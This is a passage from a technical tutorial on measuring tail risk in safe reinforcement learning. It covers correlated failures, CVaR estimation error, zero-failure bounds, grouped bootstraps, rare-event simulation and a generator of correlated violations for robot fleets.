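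Existing methods generally failed to combine safety with memory of earlier conditions, and the remedies Coursey and colleagues tried helped only partly. Their tests are also easier than a real change of season in one respect, because the agent knows when conditions change. On a factory site, every robot in the fleet would have to detect the first icy morning itself, all on the same day.

### When independence is close enough

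The answers to some questions do not depend on whether failures are independent. The expected total cost of a fleet is the sum of the individual expected costs, however strongly the failures are linked. Even CVaR at 0.1 changed little in the fleet example.

For two safeguards, the beta factor model gives a simple test. Joint failures are approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{p}+(1-\beta)^2$$

times as frequent as independence predicts. Independence is therefore a fair approximation when the shared fraction $\beta$ is much smaller than the failure probability $p$. At $p=1\%$, a shared fraction of 0.1% raises joint failures by only about 10%. More reliable components need a much smaller shared fraction, which is harder to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption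 of independent failures for software that must be extremely reliable.

Using different designs and separate sites can reduce the shared fraction. Nuclear analysts generally believe that equipment is less strongly linked across reactor units than within one, but Ma and colleagues say a study to measure this is still planned.

Separating the robots can greatly reduce the chance of the largest failures. Suppose the company divides its 100 robots equally among ten sites, and each site has an independent shock on one day in 1,000. The average number of failures is still one per day. The chance of ten or more failures falls from about 10 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, and the chance of 20 or more falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 100 million. These figures assume that the sites have no shocks in common. A faulty software update sent to all ten sites on the same night would again expose all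 the robots to a single shock.

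## What a limited number of test episodes can show

A fleet-wide failure that happens on one day in 1,000 will probably not appear in a test of 100 days, even with a perfect generator, because the test still contains only 100 draws. The number of episodes and how closely they are related limit what a test can show about rare failures.

### The error in an estimated CVaR

The average of the ten costliest episodes in a test of 100 is only an estimate of CVaR at 0.1. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is approximately

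$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\mathrm{SD}\bigl[(C-q)^+\bigr]}{a\sqrt n}$$

for $n$ independent episodes. Here $q$ is the value at risk, where the tail begins, and $(C-q)^+$ is the amount by which a cost exceeds it, or zero if it does not. The mean has a standard error of $\mathrm{SD}[C]/\sqrt n$. The table shows how many times larger the standard error of CVaR is, calculated for large samples.

| Tail share | Gaussian costs | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
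|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 28 |

At a tail share of 0.1, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many episodes if costs are Gaussian and 18 times as many if they follow this t distribution. The two distributions have almost the same CVaR at 0.1 when their variances are equal, so the heavy tail mainly makes CVaR harder to estimate.

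The TRPO-Lagrangian policies on PointGoal1 have an estimated standard deviation of 36, so the Gaussian factor gives a standard error of about 7 for a CVaR estimated from 100 episodes. Their CVaR of 110 is therefore clearly above the budget of 25, but not clearly better than SAC-Lagrangian's 116. Tetteh and Fleming tested every policy on the same 100 layouts, which makes comparisons less noisy if the same layouts are difficult for the different policies.

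The formula fails when the variance is infinite. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) handles this case by leaving out losses above a limit that rises as the sample grows. This stabilises the estimate but requires a known bound on one of the distribution's moments. In a small safety test, it could also remove the episodes that matter. Even with finite variance, confidence intervals can be unreliable. In simulations for *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), the share of 95% intervals that contained the true CVaR approached 95% more slowly for heavy-tailed data.

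The estimate also tends to be too low. CVaR can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(C)=\min_t\Bigl\{t+\tfrac1a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-t)^+\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

and the estimate uses whichever $t$ gives the lowest value on the sample. For Gaussian costs and 100 episodes, this bias is only about 0.03 standard deviations. For the loading yard, where one shift in ten is crowded and the true CVaR at 0.1 is 100, it is much larger. A test of 100 shifts can never give a higher figure, and it gives a lower one whenever fewer than ten of the shifts are crowded, which happens 45% of the time. The average estimate is about 88.

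### Failures that never appear

If a failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode, the probability that 100 independent episodes contain none is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. A test of 100 episodes will therefore probably show no failures, whether the failure is harmless or catastrophic.

Zero failures still give an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

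$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

For 100 episodes the bound is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 episodes without a failure.

CVaR estimates from a limited number of episodes can be far off. The robot described earlier usually has five violations per shift but has 1,000 if it gets stuck. If it gets stuck on one shift in 500, its CVaR at 0.1 is about 25, just within the budget. No test with 100 shifts gives an estimate near that value. In 82% of such tests, the robot never gets stuck and the estimate is 5, while in the other 18% the estimate is at least 104.5.

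The estimated standard error does not reflect this, because it is zero when all 100 shifts have five violations. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed episodes, also have zero width. The bound on the failure rate is more informative because it allows for a 3% chance of getting stuck, which would put CVaR at about 299. If the size of the loss is known, showing with 95% confidence that CVaR is within the budget takes about 1,490 shifts without a stuck robot.

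The same reasoning applies to training runs. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), when none of 50 runs reaches a later phase of its task, the 95% interval for the probability that a new run will reach it is 0% to 7.1%. So even 50 runs cannot rule out an outcome that affects one run in 20.

### Episodes that share conditions

The 3% bound assumes that the 100 episodes are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of ten, with each group sharing a layout or a day's weather. If $m$ is the group size and $r$ is the intraclass correlation between two episodes in a group, the effective number of episodes is

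$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent episodes that would estimate the failure rate equally well. With $r=0.5$ it is $100/5.5$, or about 18, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 3% to about 15%.

That bound is approximate, because the probability of a test with no failures depends on more than the correlation. An exact calculation also gives about 15% if a few groups are dangerous and the rest are perfectly safe, but about 10% if the groups' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities. If every episode in a group has the same outcome, the test contains only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%.

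Adding episodes to the same groups helps very little. With ten groups and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 20, however many episodes each group has. An experimenter with time for 100 more episodes should run them in new layouts or new weather. Even at a correlation of 0.045, 100 episodes from a single group have an effective number of about 18, and they cannot be used to estimate how groups differ.

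### Variation between episodes and between training runs

A trained policy can perform differently from one episode to the next, and retraining the same algorithm with a different seed can produce a very different policy. Someone deploying a particular robot needs to know how its performance varies between episodes, while someone choosing an algorithm also needs to know how often training produces a bad policy.

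Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, studied how a policy's returns vary between episodes. They trained four algorithms on simulated robots, with ten seeds each, and ran every policy 256 times. With noise added to the Ant robot's actions, SAC's average return was 6,752, compared with 4,349 for an evolution strategy, which learns by perturbing the policy's parameters. But SAC's returns varied far more. Their median absolute deviation, the median distance of a policy's returns from their own median, was 119, compared with 0.87 for the evolution strategy.

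Flageat and colleagues chose the median absolute deviation because a few unusual episodes barely affect it, which makes it a poor measure of rare failures. Their opening example is a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If all the excellent breakfasts earn the same return, the median absolute deviation is zero, the same as for a robot that never burns anything. CVaR at 0.1 would distinguish the two robots.

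Variation between training runs can be just as large. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained eight algorithms, including an unconstrained one, with 20 seeds each on eight tasks. The 95% interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm trains reliably.

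A driving experiment shows how much the unit of analysis matters. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also uses a vision-language model to recognise danger in camera images before a collision. They trained each method with five seeds and tested each policy for 20 episodes in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. The table gives the percentage of each policy's test episodes that were catastrophes.

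| Training seed | Medium map, standard | Medium map, with warnings | Hard map, standard | Hard map, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 123 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| 456 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 789 | 60 | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| 2024 | 15 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| Average | 41 | 26 | 33 | 31 |

On the medium map, the warnings reduced catastrophes by 15 percentage points. Tetteh and Fleming resampled individual episodes to get a 95% interval of 5 to 26 points for the reduction. Treating the five policies as the units gives a much wider interval, from a reduction of 40 points to an increase of 10. The warnings may well help, but five training runs per method do not establish that they do.

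On the hard map, the average obscures large differences between policies. With warnings, one policy had no catastrophes in 20 episodes and another had them in 55%. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the lack of improvement to a few catastrophic seeds, and they trace the worst one to low costs early in training, which left its weight on cost at only 0.10. A low weight cannot be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the training with a higher initial weight, the same seed finished with a weight of 1.57, the highest of the five, and still had catastrophes in 55% of episodes.

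Averaging CVaR across policies can also hide a bad training run. Suppose four of five policies never incur a cost and the fifth incurs a cost of 100 in every episode. Their CVaRs average 20, which is within a budget of 25. But if one of the five policies is chosen at random, an episode has a one in five chance of costing 100, so CVaR at 0.1 is 100.

### Intervals and repeated comparisons

Most of the recommended remedies for noisy comparisons were developed for average performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games. When researchers compared average scores from five runs per game, a change with no real effect looked beneficial more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

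The interquartile mean is unsuitable as the only summary of safety because it excludes the worst results. On the hard map, it drops the highest and lowest of the five results, giving catastrophe rates of 35% for the standard method and 33% with warnings. This barely changes the comparison, but it leaves out the policy with a 55% catastrophe rate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends bootstrap intervals, because scores are often skewed or heavy-tailed. When episodes or policies come in groups, the resampling has to keep each group together:

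1. Choose the groups, for instance all episodes from one trained policy or one day's weather.
2. Draw as many groups as the test contained, with replacement, and keep every episode in each group drawn.
3. Calculate CVaR, or the difference between two methods, from the new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For the medium map, resampling whole policies gives an interval of roughly −33 to +4 points. This is narrower than the −40 to +10 interval above because the simple bootstrap doesn't adjust for having only five groups. It also treats the test roads as fixed. Every policy drove the same 20 scenarios, so a claim about new roads would require resampling the scenarios too.

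A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit on risk, and the basic bootstrap is less accurate for one-sided limits than for two-sided intervals. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) reports that the method's coverage error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for two-sided intervals but only $1/\sqrt n$ for one-sided ones, where $n$ is the number of independent episodes. Running four times as many episodes would therefore only halve the coverage error of an upper limit.

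More specialised intervals for CVaR exist. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) derives them for extrapolated tails. *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model* (2026) constructs bootstrap intervals for regression models of expected shortfall (the usual name for CVaR in finance) and tests them at a tail share of 0.1. These methods can use the available data better, but they cannot reveal kinds of failure that are absent from the data.

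When a study compares many methods, some differences will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is slightly less strict. With $k$ comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against $0.05/k$, the next against $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on until one misses its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, applies Holm's method within seven families of tests and again across all 290 tests. It treats training seeds as the units of replication and warns against counting 200 test questions as 200 independent seeds.

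With few training runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible. A permutation test calculates how often randomly relabelling the runs would separate two methods at least as clearly as the real labels do. Tetteh and Fleming point out that three runs per method allow only 20 labellings, so the one-sided p-value cannot be below 0.05. Hou and colleagues made 30 comparisons with five runs per method. The smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, but the Bonferroni threshold for 30 comparisons is 0.0017. A difference would therefore not be significant even if every run of one method beat every run of the other. Meeting the threshold would require at least six runs per method.

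### Finding rare failures faster

In a simulator, an experimenter can make failures more common and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling does this by changing the probabilities in the generator and weighting each episode by

$$w=\frac{\text{probability under the original generator}}{\text{probability under the changed generator}} .$$

Suppose a robot has an accident only when two safeguards fail on the same shift. Each fails with probability 0.01, and the generator treats them as independent, so an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The experimenter raises both failure probabilities to 0.5 and simulates 10,000 shifts. About 2,500 of them end in an accident, each with a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^2=0.0004$. The estimated accident rate is

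$$\frac{2{,}500\times0.0004}{10{,}000}=0.0001 ,$$

with a 95% interval of about 3.4% in either direction. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 33 million shifts for the same precision.

The method works best when the experimenter changes only a few random draws per episode, because the weights for the changed draws multiply. Suppose a robot faces an independent 1% hazard at each of 1,000 steps and the experimenter doubles that hazard. The weights then vary so much that 10,000 episodes estimate an ordinary average only about as precisely as 60 unweighted episodes would.

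Splitting keeps the simulation's probabilities unchanged but runs more simulations from episodes that have already become dangerous. The experimenter might save each simulation in which the robot comes within four metres of a person, make several copies, and continue each with new random draws, then do the same with the copies that come within two metres. If a tenth of the initial runs come within four metres, a tenth of the runs continued from there come within two metres, and a tenth of the runs continued from that point end in a collision, the estimated collision probability is $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, splitting needs 3,000 partial runs to match the precision of about 37,000 complete runs without splitting.

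Splitting helps little with failures that give no warning, because there is no intermediate stage to save. It also needs randomness after the point where an episode is copied. In a simulator that randomises only the starting layout, every copy of an episode would end the same way if the policy were deterministic.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the robot fail. This agent controls disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians, and is rewarded for causing failures through the most likely sequence of events it can find. The method can find plausible accidents that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen.

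All three methods rely on the assumed generator. If the two safeguards share a tenth of their failures, as in the beta factor example, the true accident rate is about 0.00108, far outside the narrow interval around 0.0001. More simulated shifts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Adaptive stress testing has the same weakness. A single arriving lorry could bring five pedestrians into the road at once, but if the generator gives each of them an independent 1% chance of stepping out, it assigns that event a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and the second agent is unlikely to try it.

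Importance sampling lets an experimenter check how much the assumption matters without running another simulation. The 10,000 simulated shifts already include about 2,500 double failures, and giving each one a weight of $0.00108/0.25=0.00432$ produces the accident rate with shared causes. An experimenter who is unsure of the shared fraction can repeat the calculation for several values, provided that a double failure has the same consequences whatever caused it.

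### What to report

Most of these problems are easier to find when researchers publish the individual results. A useful report of a safety test would include:

- **The return and cost of every episode**, labelled with its training seed and test conditions. The labels should identify the scenarios that actually ran. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiment, MetaDrive's default settings first mapped the supposedly new test scenarios onto roads from the training set. Both methods then had catastrophe rates of around 40%, and the gap between them appeared only after a correction.
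- **CVaR at several tail shares**, such as 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, with the number of episodes in each tail, which is only one for the worst 1% of 100 episodes.
- **Results for each trained policy** as well as the average, including the worst policy. Tetteh and Fleming also recommend reporting how often episodes are safe and what return those safe episodes earn, which helps to identify robots that avoid danger by doing nothing.
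- **The group structure**, meaning which episodes share a policy, layout or period, how many groups there are, and the estimated correlation within them.
- **Intervals that respect those groups**, with an upper bound for any failure that did not occur and the total number of comparisons made.
- **The generator's assumptions about dependence**, especially for rare-event estimates, together with the results under at least one alternative.

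## Building a generator of correlated failures

An experimenter who wants to report results under different assumptions about dependence needs a generator with a separate setting for each source of dependence. The generator described here has seven parts and extends the loading-yard example to several robots, each with several safety rules.

### The seven parts

| Part | What the simulator does | What a test misses without it |
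|---|---|---|
| Hidden regime | Sets conditions, such as ice, that last for many episodes | Long bad periods |
| Frailty | Draws a factor for each robot that scales its violation rate for the whole episode | Shifts that are bad from start to finish |
| Common shock | Occasionally exposes many robots and rules to danger on the same step | Simultaneous failures |
| Hazard rate | Makes violations more or less likely depending on the robot's state and action | The benefit of careful behaviour |
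| Rise after a violation | Increases the violation rate for a while after each violation | Chains in which one violation leads to others |
| Severity | Draws the size of each loss from a distribution with a stated maximum | Rare, very large losses |
| Damage or termination | Leaves the robot impaired, or ends its episode, after some violations | Losses that no later action can undo |

The hazard rate makes the danger an agent faces depend on its policy, so the test can distinguish a careful robot from a reckless one. The hazard rate also produces long stays in a hazard, because a robot stuck among people remains in a dangerous state until it gets out.

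The agent cannot see the regime, the frailty or a coming shock, but it can learn from what happens. Suppose a robot in the yard has five violations in the first 100 steps of an average shift, and the frailty has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 2. After $n$ violations in those 100 steps, the best estimate of the frailty is $(2+n)/(2+5)$, or about 0.3 after none and 2 after twelve. A robot that tracks this estimate can leave the yard early on a bad day, which is impossible for a policy that ignores the episode's history. Independent violations at a known rate would not expose that weakness, because early violations would not help predict later ones.

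### Sampling an episode

Let $i$ index the robots and $j$ the safety rules. A robot that takes action $a$ in state $s$ breaks rule $j$ at an ordinary rate $h_j(s,a)$, and when a shock reaches it, it breaks the rule with probability $x_j(s,a)$. The other parameters are constants.

1. **Regime.** Keep the previous episode's regime with probability $1-\epsilon$, and otherwise draw a new one from a fixed distribution. Regime $g$ has a multiplier $m_g$ for the violation rate and a shock probability $q_g$ per step.
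2. **Start.** For each robot, draw a starting state and a frailty $Z_i$ from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape $k$. Set the memory of recent violations, $X_i$, and the damage indicator, $D_i$, to zero.
3. **Action.** Let each robot observe its state $s_i$ and choose an action $a_i$.
4. **Shock.** Start a shock with probability $q_g$. If one starts, let it reach each robot independently with probability $\varphi$. Set $H_i=1$ for the robots it reaches and $H_i=0$ for all others.
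5. **Violations.** For each robot and rule, calculate the probability of an ordinary violation:

$$p_{ij}=1-\exp\bigl[-m_g\,Z_i\,h_j(s_i,a_i)\,(1+X_i)\,(1+\theta D_i)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ is the extra risk from damage. Then record a violation with probability $1-(1-p_{ij})(1-H_i\,x_j(s_i,a_i))$.

6. **Severity.** For each violation, draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and add the cost

$$L=\bigl[1-U(1-\bar L^{-\kappa})\bigr]^{-1/\kappa},$$

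which follows a power law with index $\kappa$ between 1 and the maximum $\bar L$.

7. **Aftermath.** Multiply $X_i$ by $\delta$, a number below 1, and add $b$ if the robot broke any rule on this step. After a violation, set $D_i=1$ with probability $\omega$, and end that robot's episode with probability $\eta$.
8. **Movement.** Move each remaining robot to its next state, less accurately if it is damaged. Return to action selection (3) until the last step.

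An experimenter can switch off any part of the generator. Using one regime and a very large $k$, with $q_g$, $b$, $\omega$ and $\eta$ set to zero, removes every source of dependence except the robot's own movements. Setting $\bar L=1$ gives every violation a cost of 1.

The parts interact, so changing one can also change the average violation rate. Suppose the target is a violation on 5% of steps, with $b=1$ and $\delta=0.9$. Each violation then adds a total of $b/(1-\delta)=10$ to the memory over later steps, so the ordinary rate has to fall to about $0.05/(1+10\times0.05)=3.3\%$ to keep the average at 5%. At that rate, each violation directly causes about a third of a further violation on average. But for a robot with a frailty above 3, each violation causes more than one further violation on average, so violations can continue for the rest of the episode. With a shape of 2, this applies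 to about 1.7% of episodes. The experimenter should therefore find the average by simulating the combined generator, because adding up the separate effects would miss these episodes.

### Two checks before any comparison

A comparison of risk-averse methods needs a task in which the agent can give up some return to reduce its risk, and in which at least one policy meets the budget and still does useful work. An experimenter can check both with a few hand-written policies before training anything.

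Suppose a robot delivers 30 parcels if it spends the whole shift in the yard and 20 if it keeps to a hazard-free footpath. A full shift in the yard produces 50 violations on average, with a frailty of shape 2. The table shows what happens if the robot divides its time between the yard and the footpath, assuming that violations follow a Poisson distribution given the frailty.

| Share of shift in the yard | Parcels | Mean violations | CVaR at 0.1 |
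|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 18% | 21.8 | 9 | 24 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 65 |
| 100% | 30 | 50 | 129 |

This task passes both checks. Risk falls steadily as the robot gives up parcels, and a robot that spends 18% of its shift in the yard stays within a budget of 25. Without the footpath, the robot could meet the budget only by stopping work for most of the shift, so the task would reward idleness.

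Training agents can also help check whether a task allows a policy that is both safe and productive. Tetteh and Fleming tried seven cost weights for OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah, and several produced a CVaR within the budget and a return near 2,900, so such a policy exists there. Finding no tail-safe policy on PointGoal1 is less conclusive, because training may have missed one.

Their results with eight hazards leave it unclear whether every layout has a safe route. Only 34% of episodes were within the budget. Those episodes had an average return of 27.7, slightly above the overall average of 26.8, so safe and productive episodes are possible. To find out whether the other layouts have a safe route, an experimenter could give a planning program the full map and let it simulate ahead. If the planner finds no safe route after a thorough search, the task is probably too hard for a fair comparison.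 If it finds one, the robot may still lack the sensors to follow it, so the experimenter should also test a hand-written policy that uses only the robot's observations.

### Calibrating the frailty

The generator can be calibrated to Tetteh and Fleming's PointGoal1 results. In episodes of 1,000 steps, three algorithms had mean costs between 47 and 52 and CVaRs at 0.1 between 110 and 134. The calculation below uses a mean cost of 50 and a cost of 1 per violation.

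If steps are independent, the number of violations has a standard deviation of 6.9 and CVaR at 0.1 is about 62, roughly half the measured values. With a gamma frailty of shape $k$, the number of violations is approximately Poisson with mean $50Z$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=50+\frac{50^2}{k}.$$

The second term is the effect of the frailty. For $k=2$ it is 1,250, and the total is 1,300. The contribution of the frailty to the tail also has a simple formula:

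$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(50Z)=50\cdot\frac{\Pr(\Gamma_3>3.89)}{0.1}\approx127 .$$

Here $\Gamma_3$ is a gamma variable with shape 3 and scale 1, and 3.89 is the value that a gamma variable with shape 2 and scale 1 exceeds 10% of the time. Random variation between steps raises the result to about 129.

| Frailty shape | Standard deviation | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No frailty | 6.9 | 62 |
| 4 | 26 | 104 |
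| 2 | 36 | 129 |
| 1 | 50 | 166 |

A shape of 2 is a reasonable starting point. Fitting the algorithms separately gives shapes of about 2.0 for FOCOPS, 2.4 for SAC-Lagrangian and 2.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. These differences could be due to chance, since each CVaR estimate uses only ten episodes per policy, or they could arise because some policies cope better with difficult layouts.

The gamma distribution is an assumption that does not suit every task. Tetteh and Fleming ran one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah for 200 episodes, and 85 of them had a cost above 250. These 85 formed a cluster separate from the low-cost episodes, and a frailty with two possible values would describe that pattern better than a gamma distribution would. On PointButton1, only six of 200 episodes had a cost above 250, and the costs were more spread out, which a gamma distribution can match more easily.

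### Data for the other parts

Long stays in hazards, frailty, or a mixture of the two can produce nearly the same mean and CVaR. In the table, frailty scales the chance of entering a hazard, and the chance of leaving is the same at every step. All three versions have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 36.

| Average stay | Frailty shape | CVaR at 0.1 | Correlation between costs in the two halves |
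|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 step | 2 | 129 | 0.93 |
| 8 steps | 3.4 | about 127 | 0.34 |
| 15 steps | No frailty | about 125 | 0.01 |

Recording the cost at every step would show how long the stays last, and therefore which version fits best. The long unsafe runs that Eckel and colleagues found are already evidence against the first version.

The experimenter can estimate how much of the frailty comes from the layout by running each layout several times with small random disturbances and comparing the average costs. Differences between the layout averages that are too large to be chance are part of the frailty. Tetteh and Fleming's test allows a related check because it used the same 100 layouts for every policy. If different policies tend to have high costs on the same layouts, those layouts are probably difficult; otherwise, the bad episodes depend more on the policy.

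Fitting the regime requires a record of consecutive episodes. In this generator, the regime multipliers of two episodes $d$ episodes apart have correlation $(1-\epsilon)^d$. If that correlation halves after 20 episodes, $\epsilon$ is about 0.034.

To model common shocks, the experimenter needs to know how often pairs and larger groups of robots fail together. Suppose that, beyond the number expected by coincidence, two given robots fail together on 2.5 days in 10,000 and three given robots on 1.25. Dividing the triple rate by the pair rate gives the probability that a shock disables a particular robot, 0.5. Dividing the pair rate by $0.5^2$ gives the probability of a shock, one day in 1,000.

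Forcing violations can show how much risk rises afterwards, and repair records can show how often a violation causes lasting damage. Estimating severity requires separate records of losses, because violation counts don't measure how large the losses are.

### A controlled comparison

An experimenter can start with independent violations and add one kind of dependence at a time to see which kinds change the ranking of methods. The average violation rate and the severity distribution must stay the same. Otherwise, the ranking could change because the task became more dangerous.

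| Generator | What it adds | How to keep the average fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | No change needed |
| Frailty | A factor for each robot and episode | Give the factor a mean of 1 |
| Rise after a violation | A temporary increase in risk | Lower the ordinary rate |
| Common shock | Simultaneous exposure | Subtract the violations due to shocks from the ordinary rate |
| Regime | Conditions lasting many episodes | Give the multipliers a mean of 1 |
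| Damage | A lasting increase in risk | Lower the ordinary rate |
| Combined | All of the above | Adjust the ordinary rate by simulation |

The averages cannot match for every policy, because policies respond differently to danger. The experimenter should pick a reference policy, such as one that keeps the robot in the yard for half its shift, and adjust the ordinary rate until that policy has the same average in every generator.

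Termination needs a separate comparison because it shortens episodes, so a method could look safer because its robot breaks down early. If violations occur on 5% of steps and each has a 2% chance of ending the episode, an episode with a 1,000-step limit lasts 632 steps on average and has 32 violations instead of 50.

The comparison can test the same trained policies in every generator, which isolates the effect of the test, or retrain each method in each generator, which also shows whether the method can learn to handle the added dependence. With six methods and ten training runs each, the first design needs 60 training runs and the second needs 420 for the seven generators. The smaller design can come first, followed by retraining only in the generators that change the ranking.

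Six methods form 15 pairs. The simplest result to report is how many of these pairs change order when the correlated generator replaces the independent one. Some will change order by chance, so the experimenter should also repeat the independent test with new episodes and count the reversals there. The report should also include returns and CVaRs, because a method can keep its rank while its tail cost rises above the budget.

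Common shocks provide a check on the experiment. If exposure to shocks is proportional to the ordinary hazard and each robot has only one rule, a frozen policy's single-robot cost distribution should stay the same when shocks replace some of its independent violations. A large change in the single-robot ranking would suggest a programming error or too few episodes. A change in the ranking by total fleet cost, however, may be a real effect.

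### Simulated markets

Financial researchers have gone furthest in training generators to reproduce tails. *Tail-GAN* uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial data, here price paths for several assets, and another evaluates it. A set of trading strategies turns the paths into profits and losses, from which the second network estimates each strategy's VaR and CVaR. Training pushes the first network to produce paths that give the strategies the same tail risk as real prices.

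The test data covered five artificial assets, some with heavy tails and some whose returns depended on earlier returns. There were 50,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples. The table gives the average relative error in VaR and CVaR at a tail share of 0.05.

| Source of scenarios | Error on test data |
|---|---|
| Tail-GAN trained on all the strategies | 4.6% |
| Tail-GAN trained only on fixed portfolios | 86.7% |
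| Tail-GAN trained only on single assets | 83.3% |
| Standard adversarial network trained on returns | 21.3% |
| Past data, reused directly | 3.4% |

The tests included strategies that buy or sell in response to earlier prices, so their risk depends on the order of returns as well as their size. A generator trained on fixed portfolios can reproduce the risk of those portfolios without reproducing the order of returns. Similarly, a robot simulator can match the violation rate at every step but produce the wrong distribution of total violations per episode.

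The comparison favours the full version of Tail-GAN, because it alone had trained on every strategy in the test. Its 4.6% error is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a new strategy, and a reinforcement learning agent produces new strategies throughout training. Past data had an error slightly below 4.6%. It does well here because the training and test data came from the same process, but it cannot supply new scenarios.

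*Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) later addressed some of these problems. It trains against policies that an adversary chooses, which reduces its dependence on a fixed set of strategies. It also argues that researchers should judge a generator by the risk measure and decisions they care about, since matching the extreme tail alone may not be enough. That standard is sensible for robots too, since a generator for comparing two delivery routes has to reproduce the difference in risk between them.

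*Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) instead presents GRID, a method that searches for varied and plausible financial crises, using data from 1996 to 2023 that includes three real crises. The paper reports better diversity, realism and tail coverage than methods based on reinforcement learning or random sampling. Such a search can suggest shocks that nobody thought to include. But generative flow networks learn to sample scenarios in proportion to a score, so a scenario's frequency in the output may not match its real probability.

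### Simulated traffic with a realistic crash rate

Road traffic allows a more direct check, because police record crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using a neural network trained on recorded vehicle movements to predict what each driver will do next. Crashes are so rare in such recordings that vehicles controlled by the network alone crashed far too often.

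They solved this with a filter. When the predicted movements would cause a crash on the next step, the simulator allows it with a small probability and otherwise uses a second network to steer the vehicles apart. Yan and colleagues set that probability in two stages:

1. Use the same probability $u$ for every type of crash. Run the simulation, multiply $u$ by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one, and repeat until the rates agree.
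2. Give each type of crash $j$ its own probability:

$$u_j=u\cdot\frac{\text{real share of type }j}{\text{simulated share of type }j}.$$

If rear-end collisions made up half of simulated crashes but only a quarter of real ones, for example, their probability would halve.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. Yan and colleagues had tuned the simulator to the real crash rate and mix of crash types, so this agreement mainly shows that the calibration worked. The simulated distributions of crash severity and of near-miss measures, such as the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, were also close to the real ones. These are better evidence that the simulator is realistic, because it had not been tuned to them directly.

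The simulator is less suitable for studying correlated failures. Each run ends at the first crash, so one crash cannot cause another. The drivers react to one another, but the model samples their next movements independently, given their recent paths. It includes no shared condition, such as ice, that would make all drivers more likely to crash on the same day. The simulator can therefore match the average crash rate but get the distribution of crashes per day wrong. Yan and colleagues also note that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle, in which case the hazard would depend on the agent being tested.

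A calibration for one place may not suit another. The roundabout had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Its rate was roughly 200 times the average the paper quotes for human drivers, which is one crash per million miles.

### Faults injected into trained agents

Another approach changes the agent's actions and leaves the environment unchanged. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) created faulty runs of trained policies in seven standard environments, including the Atari game Pong and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. A fault replaces the policy's chosen action with another. Most environments have ten fault types, and the simulator triggers the selected type with a fixed probability at each step. A probability of 1 makes the fault persistent.

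The collection contains 10,000 runs of up to 200 steps in each of six environments and 3,000 in the pole-balancing task. It is for testing programs that identify which fault occurred, so it provides no comparison of different agents' safety. Its two kinds of fault are still a convenient way to vary the dependence between failures.

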